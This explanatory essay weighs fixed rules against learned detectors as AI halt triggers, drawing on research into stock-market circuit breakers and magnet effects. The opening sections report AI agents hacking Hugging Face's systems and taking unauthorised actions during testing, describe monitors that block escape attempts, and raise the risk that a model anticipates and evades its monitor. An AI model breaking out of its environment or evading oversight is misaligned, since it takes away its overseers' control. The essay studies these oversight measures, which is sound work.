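# Should AI pause and shutdown triggers be fixed rules or learned detectors?

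## What a halt trigger is and the choices in designing one

A halt trigger is a arrangement for deciding when an AI system, or the work of building one, must stop. AI developers use two broad kinds. The first is a fixed rule, such as a promise to stop training a model once it can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Its test is written down in advance and changes only by an explicit decision. The second is a learned detector, which has no written test and relies on the output of a model trained on examples, or of an AI model asked to review another system's work and flag problems. People can predict when a fixed rule will apply and check whether a company kept to it, but they can also prepare for it, and the rule responds only to what it measures. A learned detector can catch behaviour that nobody thought to list, but it makes errors that are hard to foresee or explain.

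Fixed triggers have been an AI policy idea for several years. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model has them would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. All of them would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) discussed "if-then commitments," under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or development if it needs more time to add them. By his count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024.

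Some AI companies now use both written thresholds and trained monitors, and both can lead to a halt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That level is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer promises safeguards or a pause. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its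 latest models for two weeks. It also described a new system in which trained classifiers and AI investigators monitor models at work and page staff when something looks wrong. Anthropic had also paused some training, after its own agents took unauthorised actions, and built a classifier during the pause.

### Signal, test and response

Every halt trigger has a signal, a test of that signal, and a required response. For example, the circuit breaker that covers the whole US stock market automatically stops trading in response to a price move. US markets adopted it after Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 20% in a day.

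The signal is the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, measured against its close on the previous day. The test has three thresholds, each with its own response, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed yesterday at 6,000, today's levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800, and anybody can work them out before the market opens. No official has to judge market conditions before a halt begins. According to Hui Chen, the MIT finance professor whose research Vereckey describes, regulators wanted to let people calm down and gather information instead of trading in a panic.

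The breaker rarely fires. It stopped the market once between 1988 and the start of 2020, on October 27, 1997, and then four times in ten days at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic. When Vereckey wrote, the market had never reached the 13% or 20% level.

A fixed rule can change, but only when someone decides to change it. In the case of the US stock market's circuit breakers, regulators have replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 as the signal, loosened and tightened the thresholds several times, and changed the length of the halts. The present version dates from April 2013. Retraining a learned detector, by contrast, can change its behavior in ways nobody chose.

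AI has no single number like the S&P 500 to watch. One candidate is training compute, the amount of computation that goes into making a model. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts responded to 98 statements about thresholds and were divided over compute. Some liked that it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers can game it and any given figure soon becomes outdated. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too dangerous, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

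Company frameworks mostly rely on capability instead, and their tests are worded more loosely. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cybersecurity level if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one is. OpenAI's August 7 decision drew on expert assessments as well as test results, and the company acted before it had established that Astra met the threshold. By September 1, after further evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to do so.

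Karnofsky pointed to this difficulty in 2024. He argued that vague thresholds do little harm while models fail easy tests, because a model that fails them is far from dangerous under almost any interpretation of the threshold, but that the vagueness starts to matter once models pass. He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test that could in principle be run. One example is testing whether a model can coach a beginner through every step of a harmless exercise that is as hard as making a chemical weapon. Even that would leave a gap between a controlled test and real-world conditions. Triggers can therefore be more or less fixed. The Critical level leaves a good deal to interpret, unlike the 7% line, which leaves nothing.

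### Three choices that people run together

The designer of a halt trigger has to decide separately whether the test is fixed or learned, whether to publish it, and whether the response is automatic or waits for a person to decide. People naturally picture a fixed rule as public and automatic, and a learned detector as secret and subject to somebody's judgement, but existing triggers mix these features.

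| Trigger | Test | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | Fixed | Published | Automatic |
| Volatility interruption on Xetra, as described in 2017 | Fixed | Undisclosed limits | Automatic |
| Halt at an exchange official's discretion | A person's judgement | No stated test to publish | Discretionary |
| OpenAI's monitor that pages staff, August 2026 | Learned | Outline published, no stated threshold | Discretionary, with a pause expected |

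Xetra, a German electronic trading venue, uses volatility interruptions, the European form of circuit breaker, which replace continuous trading with a short auction. The exchange kept the price limits that triggered an interruption secret. In this table, Xetra's interruption differs from the US breaker only in that its limits were secret. The complaint that traders can see a halt coming is about published limits, so an exchange can answer it by keeping the limits secret and still use a fixed rule.

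OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses another combination, a published, written test with a discretionary response. The framework requires a model at the Critical level to have adequate safeguards while it is still in development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown on Astra as something the framework required. But an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends those safeguards, and the company's leadership may approve or reject its recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision. An outsider who has read the threshold therefore still doesn't know what will happen when a model crosses it.

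Anthropic has paired a learned test with an automatic response. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic's system scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Nolan also writes that OpenAI's new monitoring triggers an automatic pause. OpenAI, however, says it expects its staff to do the pausing, unless they can show in time that the alarm was false.

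Some pauses have no trigger in this sense. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the company's next frontier model by six weeks to work on security and safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend the delay if he was not personally satisfied with progress by January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had objected to such ad hoc decisions when he spoke to Nolan about the summer's pauses. He asked instead for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading developers. A fixed rule would meet only part of that request, because predictability also depends on publishing the rule and binding the company to the response.

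### Pausing development and stopping a running system

A halt can mean that a company pauses development and stops training or testing a model, or that something stops a running system in the middle of a task. In their survey, Schuett and colleagues asked separately whether a threshold should trigger a pause in development and whether it should trigger a system shutdown.

A development pause is usually triggered by what a model can do. It lasts for weeks and is expensive. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to see which could safely resume. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The people who can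 anticipate this kind of trigger are researchers and managers with a product to ship.

Stopping a running system calls for a behavioural trigger, one that responds to what the system does. The model itself might anticipate the halt, so secrecy here means keeping the trigger from the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how, when the company installed a classifier in its training environments, it modified the tool to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

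Carrying out the stop is also difficult. Strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product, blocks the credentials an agent needs and lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent may have handed parts of its task to other agents. Overseers then have to track and stop those parts too, and they need a safe way to restart everything if the stop proves unwarranted.

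In practice, each kind of halt can affect the other. Anthropic's pauses in 2026 followed incidents rather than the crossing of a capability threshold. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of pre-release models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had earlier argued that advancing capabilities would create no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed. The behaviour of running systems then led it to pause development, a possibility its argument had not covered. A working behavioural trigger also became a condition for lifting the development pause. Most of the training resumed with the new classifier in place, while some environments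 stayed shut until staff could review them by hand or deploy an updated version.

### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can fail to fire in a dangerous case (a miss, or false negative) or fire in a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Moving the threshold usually makes one error less common and the other more common. Lowering a market circuit breaker's threshold to a 5% drop would catch more crashes early but also interrupt trading on more ordinary bad days.

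The tradeoff is worse when dangerous events are rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million agent sessions, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff will receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine will be real. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events, and it affects whether a company can reasonably let an alarm stop work automatically.

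Whether a halt was a false alarm depends on what the trigger is for. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time the US circuit breaker halted trading, as its rule required. Yet Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as the index approached the limit, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If the breaker is meant to stop panics, all four halts may have been false alarms, even though they followed the rule.

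OpenAI's decision on August 7 can be read the same way. A developer that pauses because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses. In this case, later evaluations showed that the caution was justified.

Even an accurate detector will also miss problems in sessions it isn't connected to. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

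### Why AI researchers look to stock markets

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for economies of AI agents, which would slow or halt the agents' activity when measures of risk pass set limits. They start from the possibility that very general AI capability will first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade tasks and information. Problems in such a network could spread between agents before any person understood them. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem for decades, because many participants react to each other quickly.

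Finance also has a record to study, because most major markets adopted circuit breakers of varying designs and researchers can examine the trading around them minute by minute. This record does not provide a set method for designing them. In Chen's view, regulators had little guidance and designed their breakers largely by "intuition and trial and error".

The comparison with AI is loose in places. A price is public and continuous, whereas a dangerous capability may show up only when someone runs the right test. A 15-minute market halt is also far less disruptive than several weeks without training. The most direct parallel is that the people or systems subject to a trigger can respond to it before it fires. Traders who see the index nearing a 7% fall may sell sooner to avoid being locked in, which brings the halt closer, a tendency known as the magnet effect.

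## Why an announced threshold can bring a halt closer

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives a theoretical explanation of the magnet effect. When traders fear that a halt will lock them in, they trade earlier than they otherwise would. This can make prices more volatile and large moves larger, even on days when no halt occurs.

Subrahmanyam also modeled traders who can choose between two markets, a "dominant" one where it is easy to trade in volume and a smaller "satellite" one. A halt closes both. Some traders switch to the satellite market, which gains business and has larger price swings. Prices on the dominant market become less volatile, but trading there becomes harder. Someone who followed only the dominant market could easily conclude that the circuit breaker had reduced volatility overall.

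### From fear of a halt to a falling price

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders have a fixed need to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how prices and trading adjust when investors know that a halt is possible. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) analyses the mechanism in a market with two groups of investors.

In the main example, two groups can lend to each other and trade a single stock, which pays out at the end of the day. One group, the optimists, forecasts the stock's value correctly, and the other is too pessimistic. The optimists think the stock is cheap, so they borrow from the pessimists to buy more than their own money would allow. Everyone adjusts their holdings continuously as news comes in, and nobody will take a position that could leave them with nothing.

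Without a circuit breaker, the stock's price S is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

1/S = w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂

Here S₁ is the price the stock would have if only optimists were in the market, S₂ is the price it would have if only pessimists were, and w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of total wealth. Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth and would price the stock at $100, and the pessimists would price it at $98. The market price is then about $99.80, close to the optimists' figure.

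The example changes if a rule closes the market for the rest of the day once the price falls by 5%. After the close, an optimist who has borrowed to buy stock cannot sell any of it, however bad the news, and he would lose all his wealth if the price fell far enough. He therefore has to sell stock to pay off his loan before the market closes. Only the pessimists can buy it, so the price has to drop until they are willing to keep all their wealth in the stock. In the invented case that price is $98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

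The optimists anticipate this and start cutting their holdings before the price reaches the limit. As the price nears the limit, it depends more and more on the pessimists' valuation. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing what the stock is worth and by bringing the halt closer, which prompts more selling. The price therefore reacts more strongly to news than it would without a breaker, so volatility rises.

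Chen and colleagues calculate this effect for a stock whose underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%. If the price reaches the limit a quarter of the way through the day, its volatility at the limit is 6%, almost twice what it would be without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through the day it is 4.5%, because a halt would then close the market for less time. The effect on the price is much smaller, at most 1.2% at the earlier time and 0.3% at the later one. The pull towards the limit comes mainly from the extra volatility.

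A rush of halts after steep falls would not by itself demonstrate a magnet effect, because a price close to a limit has a good chance of hitting it with or without a breaker. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the chance of reaching the same price within 10, 30 or 90 minutes in a market with a breaker and in one without. Far from the limit, the breaker makes almost no difference. The gap widens as the price approaches the limit, then closes very close to it, where a hit is nearly certain either way. In the paper's published 2024 version, the price also becomes more prone to sudden falls and trading activity rises near the limit. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions.

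### A worked example

A simpler calculation, separate from their model, gives a feel for how much volatility matters. Suppose the index follows a random walk with no drift, so that at every moment it is as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that it touches a limit before the close is approximately

P = 2Φ(−d/s)

where d is the distance to the limit, s is the standard deviation of the index's move over the rest of the day, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The factor of 2 is there because an index that touches the limit is equally likely to end the day above it or below it, if trading were to continue. The chance of touching the limit is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it.

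Say the index is 2% above the limit and s is 1.5%. The chance of a halt is about 18%. If fear of the halt makes traders sell and raises s to 2.5%, the chance rises to about 42%, although nothing has changed in the economy or the companies in the index. The table repeats the calculation for other distances from the limit. All the figures are illustrative.

| Distance to the limit | Chance of a halt if s = 1.5% | Chance of a halt if s = 2.5% |
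|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2% | 18% | 42% |
| 1% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.2% | 89% | 94% |

The jump from 18% to 42% is probably too big in one respect, because the calculation assumes that traders stay frightened for the rest of the day, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model volatility subsides if the price recovers. But the calculation also leaves out the effect of the selling on the price. If nervous selling also took the index half a percentage point closer to the limit, the chance of a halt would be about 55%.

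A regulator who set the limit by estimating volatility from the years before the breaker existed would expect the 18%, but volatility would be higher with the breaker in place. Chen and colleagues warn that such data can lead regulators to choose a limit that is much too tight, and in their model the underestimate grows as the limit tightens. According to Vereckey, Chen advises setting the threshold relative to a market's normal volatility, with wider limits in emerging markets, where prices move more.

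### What the magnet effect depends on

The mechanism needs four conditions:

- People know roughly where the limit is.
- They expect to lose something if the halt catches them. For investors, this is the ability to change their holdings when news arrives.
- They have time to act before it fires.
- Their actions push the measured quantity towards the limit.

The last condition failed when Chen and colleagues added an upper limit, so that the market also closed after a 5% rise. The optimists were again less willing to hold stock because they feared being stuck with borrowed money, and this again lowered the price. But near an upper limit, a lower price is further from the halt, so the limit dampened volatility and made a halt less likely.

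Whether the effect appears can also depend on which investors have most to fear from a closed market. The main version of the model allows the stock's value to fall by almost any amount while the market is shut, so optimists have to give up all their borrowing. Chen and colleagues also tried limiting how far the value could move in a day. When optimists held 30% or 60% of the wealth, the breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility. When they held 90%, it did the opposite. Optimists could then keep enough borrowed money in the stock to hold more than the whole market, and the investors under pressure were pessimists who had sold short (sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) and could not safely keep large positions through a closure. The 6% volatility mentioned above comes from the main version with optimists holding 90% of the wealth, so it shows how strong the effect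 could be and isn't a forecast for a real exchange.

The strength of the magnet effect also depends on which signal triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives the effect from different equations, in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price. In that paper, the effect is weaker when the halt depends on a preset level of volatility instead of a preset price. But anxious selling raises volatility too, so there is no obvious reason to expect the effect to disappear.

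### More halts are not always worse

A magnet effect makes halts more frequent, but frequent halts can still leave investors better off. In the 2017 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues concluded that a circuit breaker reduces welfare because it stops investors from sharing risk. In the published version, they found that overall welfare can rise or fall, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

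A pension fund that wants to reduce its exposure to shares and an investor willing to take on more can both gain from a trade, and a halt prevents that gain. But a halt also protects people who are betting on a wrong forecast, because they lose money on average. The protection was slight in the 2017 calculations. The optimists, who had the correct forecast, ended the day with an average of 90.36% of the wealth with a breaker and 90.43% without one. To decide whether a breaker does more good than harm, a regulator would need to know why people are trading, and can't learn that from the price alone.

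### Theories in which a halt calms the market

Other economists start from investors' fear of trading in a crash, when a buyer who places an order cannot be sure what price he will pay. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) argued that ordinary orders do not let traders take account of all the information they need to settle on the right price. When an unusually large volume of orders arrives, prices can end up far from where a better-informed market would put them. A well-designed halt may ease this problem and help the market absorb the orders.

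In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, Subrahmanyam explains how a halt could help when prices are falling. Informed traders who might have bought at the low price stay away because they are unsure what price they will get. During a halt, the exchange can collect orders and match them together when trading resumes, which makes it safer for buyers to return. The pause also helps investors who bought shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, their brokers demand more cash, and if it doesn't arrive in time the brokers may sell the shares to limit their losses, which pushes prices down further. A halt gives these investors more time to find the money.

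Kodres and O'Brien (1994), in *The Existence of Pareto-Superior Price Limits*, reached a similar conclusion about futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Futures exchanges often use price limits, which forbid trades outside a set range but allow trading to continue inside it. Investors face the risk that the price will move between their decision to trade and the execution of the order. No contract covers this risk, but price limits partly insure against it. When news about underlying value moves prices, well-chosen limits can make everyone better off in expectation. When a large shock to liquidity moves them, such as a wave of forced selling, the limits help people who use futures to reduce risk but harm some speculators.

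Early selling can itself be a reason to have a halt. *Circuit breakers and market runs* describes investors who sell early because they might need cash later and want to get out before everyone else. If nobody needs cash yet, this selling is wasteful, and the paper finds that closing the market would be best. But a regulator may be unable to tell these investors from those who need cash now, whom a halt would hurt. A rush of selling before a threshold therefore doesn't prove that the threshold caused it, because investors may be trying to get out ahead of each other rather than ahead of the halt.

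These theories conflict less than they seem to. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that circuit breakers tend to look better in models that include realistic features, such as unequal information among traders. In their 2017 version, Chen and colleagues deliberately started with a market that had no such imperfections, so their model could measure the harm a halt does but contained none of the problems a halt is supposed to fix. They also argued that unequal information matters less for the whole market than for a single company's shares. If they are right, the harm they describe should count more against market-wide breakers than against halts in individual stocks.

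### Traders who try to avoid a halt

Anticipation can also make a halt less likely. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, Subrahmanyam (1997) studied traders who know something the rest of the market doesn't. Their information soon goes stale, so they would normally place a large order immediately. With a closure rule in place, they trade in smaller amounts to avoid triggering it.

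According to Subrahmanyam's review, when traders hold back by placing smaller orders, dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices for small trades. Dealers do this to protect themselves when they suspect that a customer knows more than they do. Ordinary investors, who mostly place small orders, then pay more to trade, although the closure rule was meant to help them. Subrahmanyam found that adding some randomness to the rule, so that halts are less predictable, reduces the problem.

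These traders hold back because their own orders are large enough to affect whether the halt happens. Each investor in Chen and colleagues' model is too small to prevent a halt by waiting, so each does better to sell first, and their combined selling brings the halt closer. An AI developer facing a capability threshold is more like the large traders, since its own training decisions largely determine whether its model crosses the threshold.

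## What studies of trading halts found

Economists have looked for the magnet effect in trading data for more than thirty years and still disagree about whether it exists. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found inconsistent results in studies published since 2000. They explain that the question is hard because whole-market halts are so rare that most researchers have studied limits on individual stocks or futures instead, and because exchanges' rules differ enough that a result from one may not hold for another. Many early papers also used daily prices, which don't record what traders did in the last minutes before a limit. The more useful evidence comes from recent studies that follow trading by the minute or the second, and from laboratory experiments.

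### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The best-known failure of a circuit breaker happened in China. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% of its value between June and August 2015. The country's securities regulator responded with a market-wide breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. If the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

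January 4 was the first trading day under the new rule. The index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the index was down 7%, which ended trading for the day. On January 7 the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. The market lost more than 10% of its value during the four trading days the rule was in force.

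A fall toward a breaker's limit can look like a magnet effect, but the market might have kept falling without a breaker. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second records of futures that track Chinese stock indexes. They divided the trading while the breaker was in force into 624 one-minute intervals. They asked whether three things increased as the CSI 300 neared its lower 5% limit: the chance of a further fall in the futures price, ordinary volatility, and the chance of a jump (a sudden move too large for current volatility to explain).

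Neither the chance of a fall nor ordinary volatility changed significantly as the index approached the limit. Even when the index was less than one percentage point away, the futures price fell in only about half of the minutes that followed. But the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point that the index moved towards the limit, which is large relative to the average chance of 1.6%. Jian and colleagues found no such link in a period that had no breaker but in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one. They also found that trading became more urgent under the rule. Volume rose to 81 contracts a minute, from 52 in the ten trading days before the rule, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed.

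This evidence is limited. The main result is based on only ten jumps, and the link between jumps and the limit was not statistically significant for one of the three futures contracts in the study. Jian and colleagues report no major economic news on the four days, which makes the breaker a more likely cause, but they acknowledge that nobody can observe what the market would have done without it.

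Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, found a clearer effect in the shares themselves, whose prices tended to fall further as the market approached its limits. The effect was stronger towards the 7% limit than towards the 5% one. They ran more than 150,000 regressions on over 30 million observations of trading in individual companies. The effect remained after they allowed for each stock's own daily price limit and for traders' habit of selling into a falling market. It was largest in stocks that were riskier, attracted more attention or were harder to trade.

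The two studies disagree about whether prices became more likely to fall. One reason may be that Jian and colleagues left out all trading after each day's first halt, so they did not measure the approach to the 7% limit, where Xiang and Lu found the stronger pull. Xiang and Lu's sample is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it covers only four halts on two days, and thousands of stocks falling together on the same morning are not independent tests.

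Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, studied the same episode with a statistical model in which volatility depends on recent shocks and reacts more to falls than to rises. They found that the halts significantly increased volatility in the CSI 300. This is good evidence that the breaker failed to calm the market, but weaker evidence about whether traders had rushed to sell beforehand.

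In 2016 a subcommittee advising the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggested raising the first American trading-halt threshold from 7% back to 10%, because selling in China seemed to have intensified as the market neared its limit.

### Seven years of US futures trading

Chen and colleagues could test their model even on days without a halt, because traders who fear a halt should change their behaviour whenever the market gets close to one. They used records of individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold throughout that period. These futures closely track the index and are among the most actively traded financial products in the world.

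According to Vereckey, volatility rose as the market approached the threshold, and it rose faster the closer the market came. Large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume rose above normal.

But volatility can also push prices close to the limit. A hypothetical market with no circuit breaker might have 95 calm days out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1%, and five turbulent days, with a standard deviation of 3%. If prices follow a random walk, the chance of a 6% fall during the day is 2Φ(−6/3), or about 4.6%, on a turbulent day and about two in a billion on a calm one. So almost all 6% falls happen on turbulent days. A researcher who compared those moments with the rest of the year would find volatility at about three times its usual level, and could easily attribute the difference to a 7% limit even though the market has none.

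Chen and colleagues could still be right despite this example. They used their theory to predict the whole pattern, including the lopsided returns and the heavier trading, before they turned to the data. But bad news on a turbulent day could produce much the same pattern, so the seven years of futures trades are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The four US halts of March 2020

People who studied the four days on which the US circuit breaker halted trading came to opposite conclusions. In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a post for the MIT Golub Center, Kodres observed that prices fell steeply, and faster as they neared the threshold. She concluded that a magnet effect was "in play" and that the halts had slowed the selling without stopping it. She acknowledged that it was difficult to work out what would have happened without the halts.

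*Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), by the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Federation is the exchanges' industry group, so it has an interest in the answer, but its researchers used detailed records of trades and quotes. According to its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, they compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with stocks just outside it. The halts affected both groups similarly, so index funds do not seem to have made matters worse.

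US exchanges also ran their own inquiry, with advisers from large investment and trading firms. The resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. The group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% threshold. The one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the first threshold did not need to move to 10%.

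The Working Group mainly argues that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels that had little to do with either threshold. This is a poor test of whether traders sold in anticipation of a halt, because they could have rushed to sell before the 7% limit whether or not prices fell further afterwards. The timeline in the same document is more helpful.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Trading before the halt | Lowest point of the day |
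|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes 13 seconds | −8.01% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 minutes 44 seconds | −9.58% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | −12.18% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.83% |

On the first three days, S&P 500 futures had hit their overnight limit, a fall of 5%, before the stock market opened, so most of the drop to 7% happened while the breaker was not operating. On March 16, traders had only one second before the halt to rush or hold back. Any finding of acceleration or restraint on these mornings depends on a few minutes when many stocks had not yet opened on their main exchange.

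The March 18 halt was the only one that traders had a long time to see coming. The market started to drop at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the 7% limit. Between 12:50 and 12:55, just before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to its January level for most groups of securities. Quotes were changing more than usual, but buyers had not disappeared. This is probably the best evidence against a magnet effect in the US market, although it comes from one afternoon. Traders had also been through three halts in the previous nine days and knew that the market would reopen.

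Near misses matter too, because a magnet effect should turn some of them into halts. From the introduction of the current rules to the Working Group's report, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on five days, all in March 2020, and on four of them it went on to reach the 7% limit. Three of those four were the mornings when the market opened close to the limit, so they are little evidence of a pull. The other two days are too few to estimate one. On March 18 the index reached the limit, and on March 11 it fell 6.07% and turned back.

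Researchers also differ on how quickly the halts helped. The Federation found that market conditions generally improved once trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market, but finds that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after it reopened. The benefit came from heavier trading and more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

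### Thousands of short halts in Europe

European exchanges interrupt trading in single stocks far more often, which gives researchers many more cases. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European venues. As a stock approached its limit, traders became less aggressive, trading slowed and volatility eased. When a falling price triggered the interruption, the price changes reversed. These results held whether or not the exchange disclosed its limits, and at different levels of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

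Turbulence tends to make volatility look higher near a limit. This bias weakens the futures evidence but makes Clapham's finding that volatility falls near a limit more credible, because the bias probably didn't cause that result.

An average can still hide a rush by some traders. Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, compared how different types of traders behaved around halts. High-frequency firms stopped acting as market makers, who stand ready to both buy and sell, and traded more aggressively in the direction the price was already moving. Slower traders traded against the price movement and helped reverse it. A halt may therefore calm the people it was designed for while the fastest firms keep pushing the price in the same direction.

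### Laboratory markets

Researchers can run the same market with and without a circuit breaker in a laboratory, but an exchange cannot. In *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) ran nine experimental markets under three sets of rules: no interruption, a temporary halt, and a market closure. Participants who faced a mandatory closure traded earlier. But the rules did not affect how far prices strayed from the asset's underlying value or how much money participants made. Those outcomes depended mainly on whether some participants knew more than others.

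People can evidently trade earlier without making prices any worse. Higher volume near a limit therefore shows, by itself, only that traders are in a hurry, though it is often part of the evidence for a magnet effect in studies of real exchanges.

Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, built a market that was prone to runs. Each participant held one unit of an asset and could sell it at any time but could not buy it back. Those still holding the asset at the end received its full value if the situation turned out to be good, but if it turned out to be bad, they had to sell at prices that dropped with each sale. Participants did not know which situation they were in, though public signals gradually made this clearer. As in other models of runs, waiting was best for the group, but selling first could be best for an individual. The theory predicted that the first sale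 would come when participants thought the bad outcome was 67% to 80% likely.

Participants sold too early on average, with or without a circuit breaker. When the signals were unreliable, a breaker made them sell earlier still in some sessions and left them worse off. When the signals were good, it didn't change when they sold, and it left them better off because they could use news that arrived during the halt once trading resumed. Whether a halt frightens people may depend on how much they expect to learn during it. That would be very hard to check on a real exchange, where researchers cannot see what each trader knows.

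### Why the results differ

The main studies looked at quite different kinds of halt.

| Study | What stops | For how long | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Lu | Whole Chinese market | 15 minutes at 5%, rest of the day at 7% | Shares tend to fall further, especially near 7% |
| Jian and colleagues | Whole Chinese market | 15 minutes | More price jumps, no change in direction or ordinary volatility |
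| Chen and colleagues | Whole US market | 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, rest of the day at 20% | Volatility and volume rise |
| World Federation of Exchanges | Whole US market | 15 minutes | Traders hold back |
| Clapham | One European stock | A few minutes | Trading and volatility slow down |
| *An experimental study of circuit breakers* | A laboratory market | Temporary halt or closure | Closures bring trades forward |

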